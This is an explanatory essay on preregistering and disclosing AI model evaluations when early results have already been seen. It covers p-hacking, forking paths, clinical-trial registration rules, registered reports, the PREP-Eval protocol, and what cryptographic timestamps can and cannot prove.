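# Preregistering and disclosing AI model evaluations after early results have been seen

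## What preregistration does, and what seeing results takes away

Preregistration means recording a study's questions, methods and analyses in a dated, unalterable document before anyone knows the results. Clinical researchers and psychologists adopted it because researchers who can see the data have many ways to steer the analysis towards the answer they want, and mostly do so without meaning to. The practice has since spread to AI model testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration as best practice. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. In its version, testers document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they set up the model.

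Many evaluators don't think of registering a plan until they have already seen some results. They may have debugged the test on a few questions, scored an earlier version of the model, or read another laboratory's results. They can then no longer promise that they wrote the plan before seeing any results. How much this matters depends on what they saw and which decisions were still open when they saw it.

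### What goes into an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. The entry on the subject in the OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic. The researcher writes 1,000 multiplication problems with three-digit numbers, collects the model's answers, and computes either the share that are exactly right or their average distance from the right answer. The choice of measure can change the result, because a model whose answers are always slightly wrong scores zero on the first measure and rather well on the second.

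Tests of current models have more parts than this, and an evaluator can revise every one of them after a first run.

| Part | What it is | What an evaluator might do after a first run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release or training checkpoint, with its settings | Report a different version, or raise the reasoning effort |
| Items | The questions or tasks | Drop some as faulty, or report a subset |
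| Prompt | The instructions and examples that accompany each item | Reword it, or add worked examples |
| Harness | The software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers | Add a tool, allow more retries, extend the time limit |
| Grader | The script, person or second model that marks the answers | Rewrite the marking rubric, or extract answers differently |
| Metric | The formula that turns marks into one figure | Switch from average success to success in any of several attempts |
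| Pass threshold | The score at which the evaluator draws a conclusion, for example that a model has a dangerous ability | Move it |

Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices in a study that researchers can defensibly make in more than one way after seeing results. One full set of these choices is a specification. In the textbook chapter *Preregistration*, five decisions with five defensible options each yield 5^5, or 3,125, specifications for analysing a single experiment.

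A single choice can change an AI score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when all of them used the standard harness. These figures come from a vendor's leaderboard and deserve some caution, but the paper also cites a separate leaderboard, for a different set of coding tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another.

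Graders can matter as much. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined a script that read only the first character of each answer to a multiple-choice question. When a model began by reasoning aloud, with a word such as "Looking" or "First", the script marked the answer wrong even if the model reached the correct conclusion. The researchers then extracted the final answers from the same text using two better methods. With either method, at most 14 of 500 previously correct answers per model still counted as wrong.

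Evaluators should not keep a broken grader just because their plan names it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also expects some revision, since evaluators may need to refine a rubric on early outputs, and must try several prompts and settings if they want to know the most a model can do (a process called elicitation). The Network asks them to document each change and its effect on the results. But an evaluator who discovers a broken grader has usually seen the score as well, and a disappointing score gives them more reason to look for a fault.

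### What a registration fixes

A glossary of open-science terms by Elsherif, Govaart and colleagues describes a preregistration document as time-stamped and typically lodged with an independent party, such as a public repository. Outsiders can then compare the plan with the finished study and see what changed. They can do this better when the plan is detailed, because a plan "to evaluate the model's coding ability" rules out almost nothing.

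Preregistrations of work with language models need to be very detailed. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, drew up a template for studies that use a model to label or classify data. Its fields cover the exact prompt, the settings that control randomness in the model's output, the rule for discarding unreadable answers, the statistical test, and the dataset version and number of items. They also fixed thresholds in their own registration. In one task, models had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers presumed to be human work. They committed in advance to count any configuration that labelled 3% or more of the reviews "AI" as having produced a false effect. If they had chosen 3% afterwards, readers would have wondered whether a threshold of 2% or 5% would have changed the result.

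An analysis is confirmatory if its author fixed it before seeing the data it uses, and exploratory if the author chose or changed it in light of those data. One study can contain both. Calling an analysis exploratory is not a criticism, because exploration is how researchers find things nobody thought to look for. But readers can tell from the label that the author had more opportunity to arrive at a favorable result.

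A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. The researchers submit their plan to a journal, reviewers criticise it before the results exist or before anyone has seen them, and the editors accept the article in principle, whatever the outcome. Reviewers can therefore point out flaws in the design while the researchers can still fix them, and a striking result doesn't improve the researchers' chances of publication in that journal.

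All of this depends on the plan coming first, which is hard for a reader to check when the study is of an AI model. A psychologist who registers before recruiting participants has no data to look at yet. But as Thomas and colleagues point out, a released model is always accessible, so a researcher can run it, inspect the output and revise the analysis as often as they like. They could do this many times before registering a plan. The time stamp proves when the document existed, but not whether its author had already run the model, so readers of a registration for an already released model have to rely heavily on the author's word.

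### How results get into an analysis

A significance test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. The usual names for what can go wrong come from significance testing, but the same problems occur well outside it.

p-hacking means tuning an analysis until it reaches significance. An AI evaluator p-hacks by rewording the prompt until the new model beats the old one at p < 0.05, and then reporting only that prompt.

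HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known" (Kerr, 1998, *HARKing*), means forming a hypothesis from the results and presenting it as though it had come first. For example, an evaluator is HARKing if she notices that a model improved only on Python tasks and then writes that she had expected an improvement in Python. Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the harms that Kerr attributed to the practice.

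Forking paths are harder to notice in one's own work. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a researcher who runs one reasonable analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. Suppose an evaluator excludes the runs in which a new model timed out, because the timeouts look like server faults. If the older model had timed out instead, she might have counted those runs as failures. She made only one comparison and didn't search for a favorable result, but her rule still depended on the data.

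Gelman and Loken distinguish three cases, where y is the data, φ the set of analytic choices, and T the resulting test. In a preregistered study, the researcher computes T(y; φ), with φ fixed beforehand. With forking paths, the researcher also computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but the choices depend on the data. In fishing, the researcher computes the test under many values of φ and reports the best result. Researchers who are criticized tend to reply that they ran only one analysis. That rules out fishing, but φ may still have depended on y.

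An evaluator who has seen y may still choose the same φ she would have chosen without seeing it, but she can't show that she did. She may not know it herself, because people are good at finding reasons for the choice they prefer.

### How much a look can cost

Suppose there is no real effect, and a researcher runs k independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 5% for one test, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. An evaluator who compares two equally able models on ten unrelated test sets therefore has a 40% chance of finding a "significant" difference on at least one of them.

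Scores from ten prompts on the same items rise and fall together, so the formula, which assumes independent tests, overstates the risk. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated the risk under more realistic conditions. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers and split each into two groups of 20 with no true difference between them, so every significant result was a false positive. They then allowed a simulated researcher a few common liberties. The right-hand column below gives a rough counterpart of each liberty in an AI evaluation.

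| Choice left open | False positives at the 5% level | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% | Score one run by two metrics and by their mean |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% | Run more items when the first batch is inconclusive |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% | Adjust for item difficulty, or not |
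| Run three conditions, report any two or all three | 12.6% | Try three levels of reasoning effort, leave one out |
| All four together | 60.7% | |

The first row shows that correlation between tests modestly lowers the false-positive rate. Three independent tests would give a rate of 14.3% by the formula, and the three overlapping ones gave 9.5%. But with all four choices open, a researcher with no real effect to find would still get a significant result more than half the time. Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this by using the same freedoms in a real experiment with 20 students. They obtained a significant result (p = 0.040) that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made the listeners nearly a year and a half younger.

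These percentages are for small samples where no real effect exists. Gelman and Loken grant that the problem shrinks when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, as they are in some AI evaluations. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 tasks and its predecessor solved 100, choosing between two sensible metrics is very unlikely to reverse their order. The choice can change the conclusion when a result is close, such as a score just under a pass threshold.

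Many AI evaluations report no p-value, only a score beside a threshold or a rival's score, but the same reasoning applies. The highest of several noisy scores will on average overstate how the model does on a fresh run, and the overstatement grows with the number of specifications the evaluator tried. A developer who hopes to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can make the opposite error by choosing a specification that happened to score low. Some of the gain from choosing a better harness is real, because the model solves more tasks with it, but the part that came from luck disappears on new items.

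### What an AI evaluator may already have seen

Early results are any scores or transcripts, including other people's published scores, that an evaluator saw before fixing the plan. Some give the evaluator more room than others to steer the evaluation, because each bears on different choices.

A debugging run covers a handful of items, so the evaluator learns little from it about the final score. It can influence mostly technical decisions, such as how the script extracts answers, how long the model may work, and which items the evaluator considers broken. But it still gives some indication of the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use small runs to confirm, among other things, that results fall broadly in the expected range. An evaluator who keeps fixing things only until the score looks right has let her expectation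 determine the configuration.

A pilot on some of the items gives a usable estimate of the result. An evaluator can use that estimate to choose the prompt, the metric, the number of items and attempts, and the direction of the prediction. She can also decide afterwards whether to count the early data as a pilot or as part of the evaluation. Simmons and colleagues list this among the common freedoms they did not simulate, so their 60.7% false-positive rate does not account for it. A related choice is which items go into the final test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, requires anyone who tests a model on part of a longer test to state how they chose that part.

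An evaluator who has seen only the form of the answers in a pilot has much less information to guide later choices than one who has seen how many were right. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 test sets, researchers ran a small trial to see whether the answers came back in a form they could score. They tried prompts with and without worked examples, and with and without a general instruction to the model.

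Scores from an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, usually cover the whole test and often predict the new score well. They can inform major decisions, such as which test sets to include, which comparison to put in the headline, and where to set the threshold. A developer who knows that last month's checkpoint scored 48% can set the alarm threshold at 60% and be fairly confident that the new model won't reach it.

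Another laboratory's published score reveals no individual answers from an evaluator's own runs, so it is little help in skewing a rubric toward a desired result. It can still influence which test she runs, which harness she copies and, above all, when she stops debugging. The Network recommends comparing early results with published ones and investigating large discrepancies, which is a good way to catch a model that is being served incorrectly. But this also makes the published score a target, because evaluators recheck scores far from it and accept scores near it even when those contain errors too.

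An evaluator who wants a different grader after completing a full run knows the most, because she has every transcript. She can read the disputed answers and work out which rubric would give credit for them, so what she has seen can influence her choice of rubric, metric, exclusions and threshold, and she can largely predict the regraded score. Running the same items again helps only a little, since a model tends to succeed and fail on the same ones. Testing on held-out items, for which nobody has yet seen results, would give her new information.

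People disagree about what evaluators should do once they have seen early results. Strict advocates of preregistration count only a plan made before the results and treat everything else as exploration. Others would accept a late registration if the evaluators state exactly which results they had already seen. A third group considers the date of the plan secondary and wants evaluators to disclose every run and specification, registered or not. Some people who test models for dangerous abilities see a case for revising the evaluation while it runs, because a plan fixed too early can miss what the model can do.

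## The case for counting only plans made before the results

Strict advocates of preregistration would not count a result as confirmatory if the evaluator wrote the plan after seeing the scores, however good the plan and however honest the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator sees a new model's scores, then writes a detailed plan that names the test set, the prompt and the statistical test, and uses it to back her claim that the model is better than its predecessor. If the scores had come out differently, she might have written a different plan and claimed something else, so readers can't tell whether any result would have counted against her.

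### Severe tests

The technical version of this argument relies on the idea of a severe test. *Practical Routes to Preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists by Binney, Smith and colleagues, takes the term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and uses it to mean a test that can falsify a prediction, not just confirm it. Passing a severe test gives a claim some support because the claim would probably have failed if it were false, while passing a test gives it no support if it would have passed either way.

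An evaluator might compare two equally able models, hoping to report a difference. If she fixes one comparison in advance and tests it at the 5% level, she has a 95% chance of finding no significant difference, which is the correct result. If she first runs ten unrelated test sets and then writes a plan for whichever one shows a difference, that chance drops to about 60%. If she words her claim to fit whatever scores she sees, it drops to zero. She could publish the same comparison with the same p-value in all three cases. The severity of her test depends on what she would have done with other scores, which the published figures don't show.

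The psychologist Daniël Lakens has applied Mayo's idea to preregistration. As Binney and colleagues report his argument, preregistration lets readers judge how severe a test was, but doesn't make the test severe. For example, an evaluator could register the prediction that a leading model will solve at least one of 1,000 easy problems, and anyone who read the plan would see that the prediction could hardly fail. Readers of a plan written after the results can't make this judgment, because they don't know which other results the evaluator would have accepted as a success.

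Readers can sometimes judge severity without a registration, because a very large difference between two models would survive almost any defensible analysis. Binney and colleagues also grant that researchers can do work of the highest quality without preregistering and can preregister bad studies. The argument is strongest when results are close, as they often are among leading models. Strict advocates accept exploratory analyses but want researchers to retest anything important on data they haven't seen.

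### The rule for clinical trials

Online registries of study plans began with clinical trials. According to Binney and colleagues, they were originally meant to help doctors and prospective participants find ongoing trials, but researchers soon saw that a dated public plan could also reduce bias in reporting.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) set out the details the following May. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005. The editors argued that trial volunteers put themselves at risk and deserve to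 know that decisions about their care rest on all the evidence, not just the trials that authors chose to report and editors chose to publish.

Many trials were already running, so the editors gave investigators on those trials until September 13, 2005 to register them. ICMJE later acknowledged that this part of the policy had been unclear. Its FAQ page, *Clinical Trials Registration*, says that ICMJE journals will accept retrospective registration of these older trials, meaning registration after patient enrolment begins, if it happened before the authors submitted a manuscript. ICMJE made no such allowance for trials that started on or after July 1, 2005.

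The current policy is in ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, a chapter of its recommendations to medical journals. Investigators must register at or before the time the first patient consents to enroll. ICMJE gives four purposes:

- preventing selective publication and selective reporting of outcomes
- preventing unnecessary duplication of research
- helping patients and the public find trials they might want to join
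- showing ethics boards what similar work exists when they review a new study

According to ICMJE, retrospective registration, "for example at the time of manuscript submission, meets none of these purposes". This is convincing for registration at submission, but less so for a trial that investigators register halfway through, since patients could still find and join it and other researchers could avoid duplicating it.

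For AI evaluation, the most important purpose of registration is to counter selective publication, which a detailed plan can't do unless it is registered early. When investigators register every trial at enrolment, the registry includes those that later have disappointing results, whereas registering only at manuscript submission leaves out any trial they chose not to write up. Likewise, an AI developer that registered evaluations only when writing them up would leave no record of the ones it had dropped.

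ICMJE also specifies what a registration must contain. In 2005 it adopted the World Health Organization's minimum set of 20 items, including the primary outcome and when investigators will measure it, the target sample size, and the key rules for including or excluding patients. The set now has 24 items. De Angelis and colleagues complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, and ICMJE treats a registration with such uninformative entries as inadequate. It also requires the record to be public. Under US law, the registry can withhold information about some medical device trials, and ICMJE expects investigators to opt out of this. Approval by an ethics committee does not replace registration.

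A late registration is fairly easy to spot because the required items include both the registration date and the date investigators expected to enroll the first participant. ICMJE uses the date investigators first submitted the material to the registry, so delays in posting it don't count against them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, asks authors to include the registry's name, the trial's number and the registration date in the article.

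Journals are stricter than US law about late registration. US regulations give investigators 21 days after enrolling the first participant to register a trial, according to a summary from Columbia University, so investigators can obey the law and still register too late for the journals. BMJ's *Trial registration* says that the publisher will not consider a trial that began after July 1, 2005 unless its investigators registered it before recruiting anyone. ICMJE allows rare exceptions, but the authors must state in the article when they registered and why they were late, and the editors should publish their reason for allowing the exception. Editors may also consider whether the failure to register was probably intended to bias the reporting, or did bias it.

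Letting researchers register a trial up to three weeks after first enrolment may do little harm if the trial measures its main outcome after a year. The same allowance would be unreasonable for AI evaluators, who can often finish a test in an afternoon. For them, the nearest equivalent of first enrolment is the first time they run the model on a test item that will count toward the results.

Despite the threat of rejection, many investigators have registered their trials only after starting them. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, then the largest registry, rose from 13,153 before the policy to 22,714 one month after it took effect, according to *Clinical trial registration*, ICMJE's 2007 review of the policy. But *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a systematic review in which the share of trials registered prospectively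 was only 3% in 2009 and 21% in 2013. Later studies of narrower groups found shares of 58.6% in rheumatology and 69% among trials from Switzerland.

Refusing to publish unregistered work also leaves results unreported. In *Clinical trial registration*, a letter to a medical journal, Habibzadeh (2011) asks what an editor should do with an unregistered trial. The registration rule requires the editor to reject it without review, even though the rule exists so that all trials get reported. An AI evaluator would face the same conflict if an unregistered test revealed a dangerous ability. The reasonable answer is to report the finding and call it exploratory, which is already how preregistration works outside medicine. Strict advocates can refuse to count a result as confirmatory without wanting it suppressed.

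### The two stages of a registered report

A trial registry stores the plan but doesn't require anyone to compare it with the finished article. Binney and colleagues say that few if any journals require editors or reviewers to check an article against its plan, even when the journal awards the article a preregistration badge. Registered reports, which Chris Chambers introduced at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, make this check part of the publication process. More than 300 journals now offer them.

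At Stage 1 the authors submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data. Reviewers consider whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. If the editor is satisfied, the journal accepts the article in principle, so that decision can't depend on how exciting the findings are. The authors also can't pass off a later idea as their original prediction, because the journal already has their introduction.

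Authors submit the complete article at Stage 2, and reviewers check whether the study followed the plan. Authors may make only minor changes to the agreed methods, with the editor's approval. They can add exploratory analyses but can't base their main conclusions on them. This check guards against selective reporting because the reviewers have the original list of outcomes, so an author who registered four and reports one has to explain the missing three.

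Many journals also set a high standard of evidence at Stage 1. *Cortex*, for example, requires studies to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the specified size, at a significance level of 2% instead of the usual 5%. Studies that meet this standard will rarely find an effect that doesn't exist, and a null result gives readers good reason to doubt that there is an effect of that size.

The promise of publication also reduces the motive to cheat. In *Boosting Immunity of the Registered Reports System in Psychology to the Pandemic*, Sasaki and Yamada (2020) point out that authors whose plans have been accepted no longer need a positive result. Their article is mostly about a case in which the promise failed. In February 2020 a journal accepted Sasaki's plan for laboratory experiments with 332 participants, and the pandemic then closed the laboratories. He and his colleagues asked to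 run the experiments online, but the journal considered the change so large that they would have to withdraw and resubmit. It extended the deadline but would not extend it indefinitely, so they withdrew. Another journal eventually took over the acceptance. Sasaki and Yamada worry that researchers under this kind of pressure might distort their data to finish on time.

AI evaluators would probably have similar trouble, since a developer may replace or withdraw a model while reviewers are still discussing the plan. In a column for the interactive magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Gundersen reported that he had looked for registered reports in AI and found none, and that none of the top twenty AI journals offered the format. His survey is some years old, from when just over 250 journals across all fields were listed as participating, but the obstacles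 he described remain. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with a single round of review, and many of them care more about being first than about being thorough. He still concluded that he could not build a case against registered reports in AI, at least for journals and for studies that test a hypothesis.

### PREP-Eval, a protocol for AI evaluations

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle of registering first to AI evaluation without relying on a journal. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first comprehensive step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, and wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure. Its structure comes from CRISP-DM, a standard method from the late 1990s for data-mining projects.

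| Phase | What the evaluators do | What they put on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system under test, the criteria for success, the resources and the risks | |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare the available methods, choose one and specify the analysis | |
| 3. Project plan | Draft the plan, circulate it and settle the final version | Step 3.2: the plan, in a time-stamped repository |
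| 4. Data collection | Set up the test, run pilots, run the full test and clean the data | Changes made after the pilots |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its robustness | Revisions to the analysis, with reasons |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, review the process and decide on next steps | Step 6.4: the final report, with every deviation explained |

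Counting only plans made before the results means registering before running any pilots, which is the reverse of what many evaluators do. An evaluator who registers first and then finds a fault in the grader has to record the change, and readers can see that she made it after looking at some output. If she runs the pilot first, her plan will already contain the new grader, and readers may never learn about the old one.

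Carro and colleagues are strict about when the plan must be made but flexible about later changes. They consider deviations completely acceptable if the evaluators can explain them clearly, and they allow changes to the analysis plan after a first exploration of the full data. Some of those changes will be exploratory, but the original plan stays on file, so readers can compare it with the revised one and decide how much the changes matter.

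Their case for registration rests largely on the incentives of companies that test their own products. A developer can report only the test sets on which its model does well, compare it only with weaker rivals, or choose the most flattering metric. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, and found very little about why the developers had chosen the tests they reported or whether they had run others. They doubt that better reporting after the fact would be enough. They say that Eval Factsheets, a template for documenting evaluations, can make questionable practices look legitimate afterwards and give readers a false sense of quality. Describing a prompt thoroughly doesn't remove the bias from having picked it as the best of twenty.

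Supporters of counting only plans made before the results say that a team testing a model repeatedly during training should specify at the start which tests it will use to follow progress and which it will save for the finished model. The team can then look at the progress tests as often as it likes and still have a final test whose results it has never seen. This works only if the team decides early enough and the two sets of tests are different enough that it can't infer scores on one from scores on the other.

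Evaluators may file their plan publicly or privately, share it with a review board or a trusted third party, and leave sensitive details out of the filed version. ICMJE would not accept a private registration, but AI evaluators sometimes have good reasons for one. A plan to test whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon may contain material that nobody should publish. Privacy makes it easier to abandon an unwelcome result, though, because outsiders don't know the plan exists. General-purpose repositories have the same weakness. According to Binney and colleagues, researchers can keep a plan private for up to four years on the Open Science Framework and indefinitely on AsPredicted.

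Carro and colleagues describe one form of cheating, covert "post-registration", in which researchers register a study they have already finished. They argue that public registration before the run discourages this because an oversight body or auditor may require changes to the plan, and after even a minor change the finished results would no longer match it. This works only if someone reads the plan and requests a change. PREP-Eval calls only for "potential feedback" at step 3.2, so an evaluator who files privately and hears from nobody faces no such obstacle.

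Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol when time is very short, the work is purely exploratory, or the test is a well-established routine. They consider it most useful when other people will treat the results as evidence, as in an audit or a high-stakes decision. Of their six example cases, five apply the protocol in retrospect to other researchers' completed studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases therefore can't show how well the protocol restrains an evaluator who wants to protect a result, though they do show that its forms can accommodate many kinds of evaluation.

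### Running first and registering afterwards

*How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) uses the term PARKing ("pre-registering after the results are known") for secretly registering a finished study. The researcher completes an experiment, writes an introduction and method that fit the outcome, registers them, and presents the old results as new. Preregistration then makes matters worse, because readers give the study more credit than they would have without a registration.

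Yamada describes related tricks that work even when the plan comes first. A researcher can repeat the registered experiment until it gives the desired result and report only that run. She can also register many nearly identical plans and later reveal only the one that succeeded, which Yamada calls overissuing. Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Questionable research practices following pre-registration*, set out to demonstrate that researchers can still engage in such practices after registering.

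Inventing data is easier than using these tricks, but Yamada argues that fabrication is clear misconduct and heavily punished if discovered, while most of the tricks are small extensions of normal work. He imagines a researcher who has run an ordinary questionnaire survey, found a significant result and written most of the manuscript. She only has to register the introduction and method she already has, then create her data files again. He gives no estimate of how often this happens, and says that journals and reviewers cannot detect it.

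Yamada expected the richest laboratories to have the most opportunity, since experiments on people are expensive and researchers have to throw away the ones that fail. AI evaluators face much lower costs because, as Thomas and colleagues noted, they can rerun a released model whenever they like. So the objection is considerably stronger for AI evaluation than for the laboratory research Yamada had in mind.

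### Attestations, reviewers and run logs

The easiest reply is to have evaluators sign a statement that nobody on the team has run the model on the test items. The statement doesn't help anyone detect an earlier run, but signing it falsely would be clear misconduct. If Yamada is right that researchers prefer these tricks because they fall short of that, requiring a signature removes much of the attraction. The statement should name the model versions, items and people it covers, because "We have not seen the results" could still be true if a colleague ran half the items last month or the team saw scores from an earlier checkpoint. The requirement also helps honest evaluators, because they have to ask their colleagues about earlier runs before they sign.

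Reviewers can make covert registration harder. If an evaluator has secretly finished a run and a reviewer asks her to use a different prompt, she has to run the test again, admit what she did or submit the plan elsewhere. Yamada thinks strict reviews could reduce PARKing to some extent, but not if the researcher has several similar plans in reserve or picks a journal with poor peer review. In AI evaluation, a second run is easy, and she already knows roughly what it will show. A reviewer can do more by asking for new items, because she can then predict much less from her secret results.

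Run logs held by a third party come closer to direct evidence. A company that offers access to a model over the internet can record the time, account and model version of each request. If the log contains no requests with the test items from the evaluator's account before the plan's date, she did not run them through that account. She may still have used another account or provider, or her own computers if the developer has released the model's weights (the files needed to run it). When a developer tests its own model, it usually keeps the log itself, so outsiders have to trust the developer's own records.

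Yamada would go further and have a different laboratory run the planned experiment. The journal would choose one with no stake in the outcome and hide the original researchers' names from it. An AI developer could similarly give its plan to an outside evaluator. If the evaluator published the result, the developer could not report the final run selectively. The developer could still have tried the test privately before writing the plan, but it could no longer present those earlier results as the planned ones.

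### What a hash and a timestamp prove

Technical proof of a plan's date looks like a more objective solution. Yamada notes that the dates on ordinary computer files are worthless as evidence, since a researcher can change her computer's clock before saving a file. An independent timestamp fixes that problem. Evaluators could get one from, for example, PRML, a small open-source project. The claims about the software are its author's own, made in an appeal for funds on Manifund, a funding site. The money would pay for an independent security review, among other things.

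The procedure has five steps.

1. The evaluator writes the plan into a file in a fixed format. PRML uses nine fields. The format matters because a single extra space would change everything that follows.
2. She computes a hash of the file with a public formula called SHA-256. The result is a string of 64 characters that acts as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it.
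3. She sends the hash, but not the plan, to an independent timestamp authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock and signs the combination digitally, under an internet standard called RFC 3161.
4. She can also enter the hash in a public log such as Rekor, which makes it hard for anyone to remove or alter an entry unnoticed.
5. After the evaluation she publishes the plan. Any reader can compute its hash, compare it with the signed one and check the authority's signature.

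If everything matches, the reader knows this exact file existed by the time on the receipt. The evaluator can't have lowered the pass threshold from 60% to 55% after that time, because the altered file would have a different hash. She can also keep the plan secret until the evaluation is over, which is useful for sensitive tests. A short, predictable plan needs a random string added, because otherwise an outsider could hash the plan with each likely threshold until one matched.

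The PRML page says that the receipt "proves the bar was locked first". Taken literally, that is more than a timestamp can prove. The receipt shows the latest date on which the plan could have been written. To know that the plan came before the run, a reader also needs the earliest date on which the run could have happened, and the receipt doesn't provide it. The author acknowledges this further down the page, listing "execution linkage", a standard way to tie the plan to evidence from the run, as the main technical gap and the most expensive item in the budget.

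Evaluators could close this gap in some cases. For example, an evaluator could include a code from the signed receipt in every request to the model. Nobody could have known the code before the authority issued it, so if the model provider's log contains requests with the code, that run must have taken place after the plan existed.

Even so, the reader has learned about only one run. Suppose the evaluator tests the model on Monday and it scores 62%. On Tuesday she writes a plan with a pass threshold of 60%, hashes it and gets a timestamp. On Wednesday she runs the test again, with the code in every request, and the model scores 61%. The hash matches, the signature is valid, the run came after the plan, and the model passed, but she chose the threshold after seeing Monday's score. Better cryptography would not help, because the receipt is evidence that a file existed, and the reader wants evidence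 that there was no earlier run. The plan doesn't show Monday's run, and the evaluator can delete her own record of it. She could also have hashed twenty plans with twenty thresholds and published only the convenient one, which is Yamada's overissuing with almost no effort.

A timestamp still stops people from backdating a plan or quietly editing it, and it lets an honest evaluator prove the date without asking anyone to trust her files. It is much stronger evidence if she could not have run the test before that date, either because someone else withheld the test items until she registered or because the model did not yet exist. Thomas and colleagues had the second case in mind when they proposed, in the title of their paper, that researchers preregister for the next language model. An outside evaluator can provide much the same evidence by registering before the developer gives her access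 to the model. A developer can't provide it for a model already running on its own servers unless an outsider holds the test items.

None of these methods can help an evaluator who has already seen scores and says so. Strict advocates would have her report those scores as exploratory, then register a new test on held-out items or on a model she hasn't tried. If she has no unused items and people need to know about this particular model, their approach only lets her report the scores as exploratory.

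## The case for late registration with prior knowledge stated

An evaluator who has scored 200 of a test's 1,000 items still hasn't seen the other 800 scores, and she may not have decided which failed runs to exclude or which models to compare. Defenders of late registration think she should make those decisions now and write them down, along with exactly what she has already seen. The plan can stop her from changing the analysis when the remaining scores arrive, though it can't undo what she learned from the first 200 items.

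This view comes mainly from researchers who reanalyse existing data. Psychologists and epidemiologists often return to the same large survey throughout their careers. The Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, for example, began with 1957 graduates of the state's high schools and has since gone through twelve rounds of data collection. If only people who had never seen the data could register a plan, the researchers who know such a survey best could hardly register anything.

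The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit behind the Open Science Framework, published a blog post that makes this case. Its writers agree with strict advocates of preregistration that nobody can properly test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, but they see "a large grey area" between knowing nothing about the data and knowing the result. For instance, a researcher might go back to the dataset from her master's thesis to test a hypothesis only loosely related to the thesis. The writers leave open which kinds of prior knowledge are acceptable, and want researchers to state what they know in the registration so that others can judge.

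### Four categories of registration with existing data

The Center for Open Science's guide *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* sorts plans into four categories, based on what has happened to the data by the time researchers submit the plan.

1. **Before collection.** The data don't exist yet, and the researchers certify this.
2. **Before anyone has observed the data.** The data exist, but nobody has measured or reported them. Museum specimens that no one has measured are an example. The researchers certify that nobody has observed the data and explain how that is so.
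3. **Before access.** Other people may have used the data, but the researchers and their collaborators have not. They state who has, and explain why that earlier work doesn't compromise their plan.
4. **Before analysis.** The researchers have the data but have done no analysis related to the plan. They describe any other analyses that they or others have done, and explain why these don't compromise it either.

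The fourth category is stricter than it looks because calculating a summary statistic counts as analysis. An AI evaluator who has seen a model's average score on a test could not use this category to register an analysis of that score, even if she had never opened a transcript.

The Center admits that standards for registering work with existing data "do not yet exist". When researchers who follow the same people for years ask whether they can still preregister, it answers "Maybe". Someone who stood out last year will probably stand out again this year, so the researchers can predict much of the next round from the last. The Center suggests bringing in a colleague who hasn't seen even a summary of the earlier results, or analysing variables that nobody on the team has examined. If the researchers know the participants too well for that, it advises treating the work as exploratory.

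An AI developer that tests successive versions of a model on the same items has much the same problem. It could follow the Center's first suggestion by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the last checkpoint's scores to choose the metric and the pass threshold. This would work only if nobody told her the scores, which may be hard to arrange in a small team.

### Levels of bias control

Chambers (2021), who introduced registered reports, lists unclear journal policies on existing data among the format's problems. He is also a founder of Peer Community In Registered Reports, which reviews registered reports and whose decisions some journals accept automatically. The platform grades each study by how much its authors knew about the data when they submitted the plan.

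| Level | What the authors know | The platform's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing, because there are no data yet | "the data do not yet exist and thus prior observation is impossible" |
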